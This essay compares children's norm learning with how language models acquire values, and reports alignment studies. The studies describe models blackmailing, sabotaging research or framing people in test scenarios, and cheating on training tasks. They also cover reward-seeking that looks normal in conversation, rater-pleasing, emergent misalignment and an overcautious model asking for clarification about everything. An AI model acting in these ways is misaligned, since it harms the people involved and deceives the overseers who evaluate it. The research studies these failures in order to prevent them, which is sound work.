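Suppose a nursery has a rule about blocks on the stairs, and a new child has to work out what it is. She considers two possibilities, which are equally likely at first:

1. Don't put blocks on the stairs.
2. Don't let blocks stay on the stairs, whoever put them there.

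Suppose one rule forbids putting a block on the stairs, and a second rule also forbids walking past a block that is already there. Children walk past a block three times as often as they put one down, so under the second rule only a quarter of violations would involve putting one down. A teacher then tells off three children, all of whom had put a block down. This was certain to happen under the first rule, but under the second the chance is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The examples therefore favour the first rule by 64 to 1, and a child can infer that walking past is allowed without being told.

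This assumes that the teacher is equally likely to notice either kind of violation, which is doubtful because putting a block down is easier to see. If she notices every child who puts a block down but only one in twelve of those who walk past one, four-fifths of the violations she points out would involve putting a block down, even under the broader rule. Three examples then favour the narrow rule by only about 2 to 1. How much a child should conclude from the examples therefore depends on how the child thinks adults come to scold people.

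*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments Nichols and colleagues ran to test their account. Adults saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When every example showed someone doing something that caused a certain outcome, the adults readily applied the rule to other actions that caused similar outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent one. They extended the rule to omissions only if the examples included an omission.

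*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough for adults to infer a rule about acts. In the nursery, one example would give odds of only 4 to 1, so these adults may have expected such a rule beforehand. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest people learn it from the other rules they know, much as children who know many nouns come to expect new names to go with shape. In support, they found that the bias toward rules about acts shifted with the kind of rules people had learned earlier.

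Nichols's book *Rational rules* extends the approach to the idea that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. A helpful teacher who lists only prohibitions presumably expects the learner to treat everything else as permitted, since she would have mentioned any other prohibitions.

### What children did with the same kind of evidence

Adults have had decades of practice with rules, so a better test of the account is whether children also reason this way. Partington and colleagues gave 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight a related problem, in which they had to work out whom a rule covers. Participants heard about an island where Hibbles and Glerks live together and some members of each group wear ribbons. The experimenter pointed to four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and said that each was breaking the rule. Participants then had to judge whether a member of the other group would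 also break the rule by wearing a ribbon.

By the size principle, the answer should depend on how common the first group is. If that group makes up a fifth of the island's population, four violations in a row by its members are a remarkable coincidence unless the rule covers only that group. The same four violations are less surprising if the group makes up four-fifths of the population. The table gives the percentage of answers that extended the rule to the other group.

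| Size of the group that broke the rule | Ideal learner with no prior leaning | Adults | Children aged 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | 0.1% | 28% | 52% |
| 80% of the island | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults leaned in the predicted direction but drew much weaker conclusions than an ideal learner would. The seven- and eight-year-olds resembled the adults. The five- and six-year-olds mostly thought the rule applied to everybody, whatever the size of the group, although their explanations of the rule varied somewhat with the evidence. Children seem to start out expecting rules to be general, which counts against the idea that they are born expecting rules to apply only to certain groups. Nobody knows whether they learn this expectation. The results also pose a problem for Nichols, because the youngest children, who are still learning most of their first rules, used the principle least.

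Young children's judgements don't always follow the act-based rules that Nichols expects them to infer, which forbid bringing something about intentionally. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, describe how preschoolers often ignore intentions and judge by the damage. In Jean Piaget's classic example, young children think it is worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, and older children think the opposite. Researchers disagree about the age at which this change happens. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt (2017), in *Intention-Based Moral Judgment*, went back to stories from such studies after research had found that a single change of method made children's judgements depend much more on intentions.

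Other objections are philosophical. *Learning social rules* accepts that learning arbitrary rules narrowly is sensible, but argues that moral rules have purposes. A child who asks why blocks mustn't be on the stairs will learn that people trip over them, so it doesn't matter who left them there. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. He also doubts that people always change their values by seeing more examples of violations. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a friend or relative came out, apparently because they couldn't go on loving that person while condemning everybody like them.

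### From one demonstration to a rule

Children also treat a way of doing something as a rule before they have seen anyone break it. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. After each child had played with an experimenter for a while, a puppet joined in and made a move that was wrong in that game. The children often objected or showed the puppet what to do. They did this much less when the puppet made the same move in a setting where it wasn't a mistake, so they weren't objecting to the move itself. The three-year-olds were more explicit, and some said that the game didn't go like that.

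In later experiments from the same research tradition, children inferred a norm from a single demonstration. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues had three-year-olds watch an adult do something odd with a few objects, once and without explanation. Many of the children protested when a puppet then used the objects differently. They were evidently too quick to see a norm, since the adult had only acted on the spur of the moment.

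Most of these children were German, but children elsewhere also correct others. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight very different societies, then let each child watch another who seemed to break the rules. Children in all eight societies often stepped in, but how often they did so, and whether they used words or gestures, varied by society.

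Children copy pointless steps, perhaps for the same reason. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species copied the poking. When it was transparent, they could see the stick hit a barrier, and the chimpanzees mostly skipped that step while the children mostly kept it.

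Psychologists disagree about why children copy even the useless steps in what an adult shows them, which is called over-imitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues found in 2007 that three- to five-year-olds kept copying useless steps even after the experimenter had praised them for spotting such steps and told them not to copy any. Lyons concluded that children automatically assume that whatever an adult does to an object on purpose helps to make it work. Ben Kenward reported in 2012 that preschoolers protested when a puppet left out an unnecessary step, which suggests they saw the step as part of the proper way to do the task, whether or not it had any effect.

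Over-imitation lets a learner use a procedure without first understanding it. It is also how people pass on table manners and rituals, whose steps have no mechanical purpose. But its strength varies between societies. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found in 2015 that children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, copied few of the useless steps, while Aka adults copied more.

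### Choosing whom to believe

A child who learns from one demonstration needs a way to avoid bad teachers. *Balancing Majority Size and Informant Quality* (2023) summarises a large literature showing that children begin to trust people selectively at around age three.

In a typical experiment, two adults name things the child already knows. One calls a ball a ball and the other calls it a shoe. They then give different names to something unfamiliar, and the child has to decide which adult to believe. In 2007, Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each adult was right. Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult even when one had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds preferred the more accurate adult only if one of the adults had never made a mistake.

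Selective trust also affects which norms children adopt. In 2009, Rakoczy and colleagues had a reliable and an unreliable adult demonstrate different ways of playing a new game. Four-year-olds tended to copy the reliable adult, and they corrected a puppet that played the other way. Naming balls correctly is weak evidence that someone knows the rules of a game, and even weaker evidence of good values. Selective trust protects children from careless or ignorant people, but it gives little protection when all the adults around them agree on a bad rule.

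### Telling moral rules from conventions

Children treat the moral rules they pick up differently from conventions. In 1981, Judith Smetana asked 44 children between two and a half and almost five about misbehaviour at their nursery schools. Some of the acts were moral offences, such as hitting another child or taking her apple, and others broke conventions, such as not sitting in the right place for a story. The children thought the moral offences were more serious, and they were more likely to say that these would be wrong even without a rule against them.

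Donald Weston and Elliot Turiel asked children aged 5 to 11 about schools with unusual rules. Most said a school could allow its pupils to take their clothes off, but not to hit each other. So their objection to hitting didn't depend only on what a teacher had said.

Turiel thinks that children learn to tell moral rules from conventions by seeing what follows when each is broken. A child who is hit cries, and anyone can see why, while nothing much happens to a child who sits in the wrong place unless an adult objects. Rottman and Young mention indirect evidence for this. Rowdy, outgoing children may grasp certain moral ideas early, perhaps because they get into more fights and see more of the consequences. But aggression isn't an advantage in general, since empathy also helps children understand what a victim feels.

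If this is right, a child can learn that hitting is wrong from very few cases because each comes with an explanation. But she also has to care about the victim's crying, and seeing it doesn't guarantee that she will.

The distinction can't be based on harm alone. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked adults and 10- to 12-year-olds in Brazil and the United States about acts that were offensive but harmed nobody, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it. Many people, especially poorer ones, said this would be wrong in any country, so they had apparently learned to treat it as a moral matter.

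In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people use agreement as evidence of whether a moral claim is universally true, which suggests one way children could learn norms from few examples. Someone who has never met anyone in favour of eating dogs may conclude that it is wrong everywhere. Magid and Schulz (2017) propose that children could also learn norms through affection. If your grandmother cares deeply about how people fold a flag, and you care about her, folding it carelessly can come to seem wrong even if you see no point in the custom.

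### Does a child need inborn social rewards?

None of these ways of learning explains why a child cares about other people's tears or approval. Two groups of AI safety researchers have given detailed answers. They agree that most of the brain's knowledge is learned, that the genome is too small to contain a list of values, and that innate circuits deliver rewards, signals that strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led up to them. They disagree about how specifically social those circuits have to be.

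Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022. When a toddler drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the decision to reach for the cup. After enough repetitions, the sight of juice alone prompts reaching. Pope and Turner use "shard" for a learned influence like this that becomes active in certain situations, and they think adult values are collections of shards. A child whose mother brings food and warmth would similarly acquire shards that incline the child to stay near her and keep her happy.

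Turner also argues that the genome could hardly do this more directly. A gene can't specify "reward the child when her mother is proud of her", because the idea of pride is learned and each brain may store it differently. A circuit that responds to sugar or gentle touch doesn't depend on a learned idea.

Byrnes takes the problem seriously but thinks evolution solved it. In a 2024 sketch of human social instincts, he suggests a mechanism that works roughly like this:

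1. Innate circuits deep in the brain crudely detect that a person is nearby, for example from a face or voice.
2. Other parts of the brain learn to predict when those circuits will respond. These predictions come to be triggered by merely thinking about a person, too.
3. When a child notices or imagines that somebody is in pain, she briefly feels a faint version of the pain herself.
4. The innate circuits then receive two signals at once, one for "person" and one for "pain", and can make that combination unpleasant without understanding what either refers to.

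Byrnes thinks a similar mechanism gives people an inborn drive to be liked and admired. He considers such drives essential to normal human values.

One reason to agree with him is that learned associations usually fade when the reward stops. If a girl valued her friends only because they used to share their sweets, she should lose interest once she can buy her own. According to shard theory, though, a value may outlast the rewards that created it, because a girl who already cares about her friends will plan to see them and will avoid becoming someone who doesn't care about them. This explanation seems possible for an adult who plans ahead, but less convincing for a toddler.

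Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys, published in 1958, show that the comfort of contact is a reward in its own right, as well as food. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. They spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, even when only the wire one gave milk. This result is also compatible with shard theory, because soft cloth is easy to detect by touch.

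Toddlers' helpfulness is also open to both readings. In 2006, Warneken and Tomasello found that most 18-month-olds picked up a dropped clothes peg for an adult they hardly knew, without reward or praise. In 2008, they reported that 20-month-olds who had received toys for helping then helped less than other children when the toys stopped. Yet Audun Dahl and colleagues found in 2017 that encouragement and praise made infants of 13 and 14 months more helpful, and children have had a lot of encouragement by 18 months.

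### What deprivation can show

If children get their values from experience, those who grow up with very little care should differ from others. The neglect in Romania's state orphanages provided a natural test of this. One carer often looked after a dozen or more infants and had little time to hold or talk to any of them.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah studied 136 children from such institutions, aged 6 to 31 months at the start. They randomly assigned the children to foster families or continued institutional care, so the two groups should have been alike beforehand. At about 12 years old, children who had lived in institutions had more callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings, than children who had always lived with their families. Boys assigned to foster families had fewer of these traits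 than boys assigned to institutional care. The study found no such benefit for girls.

A second project followed 165 Romanian children whom British families had adopted. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as children adopted within Britain. Many of the others had lasting problems, including a readiness to walk off with strangers, but about a fifth had no significant problems at any age.

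These studies show that early care can affect how much a child feels for other people, and the random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to genes. They can't settle the argument about rewards, because both theories predict harm. The orphans had few people to trigger inborn social drives and few chances to associate people with food, comfort and play. A foster family also changes a child's diet, language and schooling at once. And none of these children grew up without any people, so the studies can't show what would remain of human values in complete isolation.

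To separate the theories, researchers would need children with an ordinary upbringing and unusual drives. The closest evidence comes from twins. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of more than 3,600 pairs of seven-year-old twins to estimate why the most callous children differed from the rest. Genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference, and growing up in the same family for almost none. That fits Byrnes's view that some children have weaker social drives from birth. But nobody knows what the genes change. If they make a child less sensitive to fear or pain, she would learn less from being scolded or hurt, and shard theory could explain the result without any social drive.

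## What does this imply for the values AI models absorb?

Two children can take different lessons from the same scolding if one is less sensitive to fear or to other people's pain. Similarly, when any learner works from a few examples, those examples leave many conclusions open, and the learner's prior determines which one it reaches. A machine that learned values from as few examples as a child would therefore learn good ones only if its prior favoured them.

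Experiments on language models mostly support this argument, but a prior determines only what the examples leave open, and a few examples that contradict a prior can override it, even if it is strong.

### What a few examples can settle

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell users the truth, and the main rival rule is to tell them what they want to hear. If each training example is twice as likely under the honest rule, each one doubles the odds in favour of that rule.

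| Examples | Learner that starts at 8 to 1 for honesty | Learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 for | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 3 | 64 to 1 for | 125 to 1 against |
| 10 | 8,192 to 1 for | about even |
| 20 | 8.4 million to 1 for | about 1,000 to 1 for |

After three examples, one learner assigns a fairly high probability to the right rule, while the other still assigns a fairly high probability to the wrong one. After 20 examples, their conclusions agree. A developer whose model needs only three examples is relying on the model's prior to supply the rest of the information.

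A learner can also be efficient by getting more out of each example. In the number game, one example from a helpful teacher changed the odds by a factor of 25, and three such examples would overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. This kind of learner depends less on its prior about honesty, but it has to be right that the teacher is helpful.

More data don't help if the examples fit both rules. If the users in every example would like to hear the truth, even a million examples won't change the odds between the two rules.

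*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this situation. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on a smaller set of documents, here written by other models. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One model trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year. Another trained on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Both models then practised on 8,192 assignments in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

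When the researchers then gave them cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had seen the same practice examples, so the difference came from the documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. So few examples could have such a large effect because the other 98% contained no information about which rule was right. If each of the 164 doubled the odds in favor of the rule it supported, together they would multiply those odds by more than 10⁴⁹, enough to override any sensible prior.

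Networks don't update odds like this, and most of the results come from a single training run in a simple invented world. But the experiment shows both halves of the pattern clearly. Worryingly, the charter model that had switched to picking cheap crews still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that followed it.

### Six thousand examples of insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of data can change a model's values a lot. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when people asked about other things, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions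 were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model behaved in general.

Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone wasn't enough to cause it. What the request implied about the author's intent seemed to matter.

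One explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a generally malicious author and 1 in 10,000 for an otherwise decent one who sabotages code. Both would write the insecure code, so the 6,000 examples don't change the 10 to 1 odds in favor of the malicious author. The code could also have been written for a security course, which is a much more common explanation in ordinary text than either of the others.

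Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks the network's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for the ones that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest effect was one they called a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers.

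Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training on insecure code. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. It took only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

In later work, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four publicly downloadable models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight standard questions were then misaligned, compared with under 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model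 misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did. A model may learn the character from stories, but to become misaligned it also seems to need examples of that character answering questions.

### Is it really a character?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona is misleading. Before any harmful training, they measured how closely the network's internal activity on each test question resembled its activity on the training examples. The further a question was from the training examples by this measure, the less harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting bad advice as code, with the same content, also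 cut the misalignment by about half on average. If the model had switched to a new character altogether, neither distance nor format should matter so much.

Nadaf's experiments give some support to both sides. In one model with 14 billion weights, blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the network's activity during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so it may have worked by preventing much of the learning.

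The security-course result didn't hold up in this model either. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The evidence that models respond to the author's intent is therefore weaker than the original experiment suggested, at least for smaller models.

Part of the effect may be forgetting. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on chemistry answers people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers don't suggest a bad character, so the new training had probably worn away some of the earlier safety training.

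Which explanation is right doesn't matter much for the argument about priors, because in all of them how far the harm spreads depends on what the network was like beforehand. Zhang and colleagues could use the network's activity before the harmful fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the question-to-question variation in the misaligned models' scores.

Changing the prior also changes the outcome. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned in other ways. When the researchers first trained the model on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and bad behaviour, the wider misalignment disappeared.

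### What models read about AI

If models pick up characters from text, stories about treacherous robots might make them more treacherous. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. In one version, they removed most text about AI. In two others, they added synthetic articles and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, for example whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own.

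| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices on situations like those in the added text | Misaligned choices on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. All the models then went through the same further training in chat and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version given good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary version (9% of the time, compared with 34%). Oddly, the version that had read about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. It may be easier to train a model out of a behaviour it represents clearly.

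However, this learning used a lot of data. The added text came to 5.5 billion tokens, which is more than 100 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard on all subjects combined.

Choosing the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an attempt to repeat the result on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. The documents had a smaller version of the expected effect on questions like those above. On more realistic tests, such as whether the model cheated at impossible programming tasks, the results were about the same with good documents, bad documents or none. Further training in mathematics and programming seemed to remove most of the difference. OpenAI used only 340 million tokens of documents, a sixteenth as many as Tice and colleagues,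 and left out safety training, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

The timing might matter too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of its pretraining documents. Each comment judged the text before it by a written set of values, much as a parent might remark on a story while reading it aloud. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only near the end.

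The early version followed the written values more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the comments did not cover. Its advantage on those dilemmas grew from about 4 percentage points in a small model to 19 in a larger one. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting users who tried to trick the model into helping with something harmful. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit by adding text only in the last tenth of training. Minder and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion weights, so nobody knows whether an early start would matter for a leading model.

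### Giving reasons as well as examples

Giving a reason, as with the blocks on the stairs, helps a learner choose between rules that fit the same examples, so the learner should need fewer examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at Anthropic. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

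| Further training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| About the same amount, with answers that explain the model's values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's written principles | 19% |

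Training on the advice worked even though the model wasn't the one facing the temptation in those conversations. It also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests more than training on the larger sets of blackmail-like situations did. A model trained only on situations like the test can pass by learning to recognise them, but it can't learn to recognise them from advice about a copyright dispute.

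Three million tokens are about 2.3 million words, or what an average child hears in four months. That is very little, but the model had already read trillions of tokens. Claude also wrote and revised the advice, so, as in distillation, the count leaves out what the teacher had already learned. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, since rewriting an answer to fit the principles can improve it in other ways.

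Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles, together with stories about AI characters who think carefully and treat people well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't claim that this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

In an informal research update, Google DeepMind describes using similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Example conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, and documents improved it on most of them. But the team spent many weeks getting the documents to work at all. An early set of conversations was meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, but the model learned to ask for it about everything, including "What is 1+1?".

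Describing a rule is much less effective than describing it and showing examples. The charter that Baines and colleagues used had seven clauses, and in one experiment their practice examples covered only five. The documents raised the larger model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This fits the Anthropic results, where principles and examples together worked best, but it suggests that good behaviour will be harder to teach for situations in which nobody can demonstrate it.

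### Human concepts without human drives

A language model has none of the inborn drives and reactions that may lie behind a child's concern for others, such as hunger, comfort from touch and distress at another baby's crying. Training on human text might, however, produce something similar.

By the end of pretraining, a model has read millions of descriptions of kindness, betrayal and guilt, so a developer doesn't have to teach it what they are. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. This would explain why a few million tokens of advice can change a model's behavior so much, since they would only have to select a decent character that the model can already imitate. It would also explain why a few thousand examples of bad code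 can select a nasty one.

A model can have a concept without acting on it. Google DeepMind's models learned to list their intended traits before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Claude, after training on Anthropic's principles, also gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

A general preference for simplicity helps with learning languages but could be harmful when a model learns values. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a learner can prefer a simple rule that fits its training slightly less well to a complicated one that fits it better. Human values are complicated, so a model might learn a simpler rule that usually matches them. For example, "Never upset the user" is much simpler than a proper account of when to tell someone bad news, and it gives the right answer most of the time. The argument is theoretical,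 and nobody has measured how strong this preference is when large models learn values.

All the experiments above used systems that had read a great deal of human writing. If Byrnes is right that someone will build a far more efficient learner on the brain's principles, that learner might need little human text, and it would have human drives only if its designers added them. It could then lack both the drives that push people towards human values and the text that pushes language models towards them. This is an inference, since no such system exists to test.

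### Who picks the experience?

Sample efficiency would make it much easier for people to read a model's training data as a safety measure. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person could read 100 million words, the BabyLM limit, in about 3.3 years. Forty people could do it in a month. Reading 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, would take one person about 375,000 years.

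Developers already use software to check text on that scale. Minder and colleagues used a program to score all of their roughly 500 million documents for harmfulness, which would have taken one reader about 12,500 years. But a program makes mistakes, and a small dataset would let people check its decisions.

Reading every training example still wouldn't be enough to catch every problem. Google DeepMind's clarifying questions were each reasonable, and the problem was visible only across the whole set. The chemistry answers that people had voted for also looked harmless. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen and Bruce W., 2026) tested whether an AI system could read sets of fine-tuning examples and estimate the chance of each kind of misalignment before anyone trained on them. Its forecasts were well above chance, but not yet reliable enough to decide what to include. A learner that needs only a few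 good examples may also be misled by only a few bad ones, so a single mistake in a small dataset could matter more.

Children learn efficiently partly because they choose their own experience. If a machine became efficient in the same way, the benefit would also largely disappear, because developers would have no finished dataset to read or run forecasts on. A model that learns by trial and error already produces much of its own training data, but its developers choose the tasks.

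A learner that chooses its own data can also preserve a mistaken prior by avoiding the evidence against it, as with the block machine that ignored heavy blocks. A model that had concluded that people always prefer reassurance might stop asking the questions that would prove it wrong. Developers could respond as parents do, by controlling where the learner can go rather than each thing it sees there. These are inferences from simpler learning problems. None of the studies described here let a model choose its own data and then measured the effect on its values.

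### Guessing what the trainer wants

If models could infer what a teacher means, as children do, developers would have fewer misunderstandings to correct. A model that could infer why its training data included insecure code might learn to write examples for a security course without concluding anything about its own character. It might also infer that a request to "make the tests pass" isn't permission to delete the tests.

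But a trainer's intention and a trainer's approval are different things, and the better a learner is at modelling the trainer, the more easily it can tell them apart. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and they wrongly reward the less truthful of two answers 5% of the time. A typical set of 100 ratings then contains five mistakes. A learner could explain the ratings in two ways:

1. The raters want the truth, and each rating has a 5% chance of being a mistake.
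2. The raters reward whatever convinces them, and the learner knows them well enough to predict every rating.

The probability of exactly these ratings is 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 400 million, under the first explanation and 1 under the second. A prior that strongly favoured honesty could still outweigh this evidence after 100 ratings, but probably not after a thousand. The calculation exaggerates the gap, because no learner could predict people perfectly. But it shows how feedback with mistakes can teach a perceptive learner to please its trainers, even when all of them want honesty.

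A less perceptive learner would have to treat the same mistakes as noise, so here a better learner could end up with worse values from the same data. Explaining what the ratings are for might help, because a model that knew about the mistakes could allow for them. That is again an inference, and the Anthropic experiments on giving reasons didn't test it.

It may be hard to tell which lesson a model has learned. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but it looked the same as an ordinary model in tests that involved only conversation.
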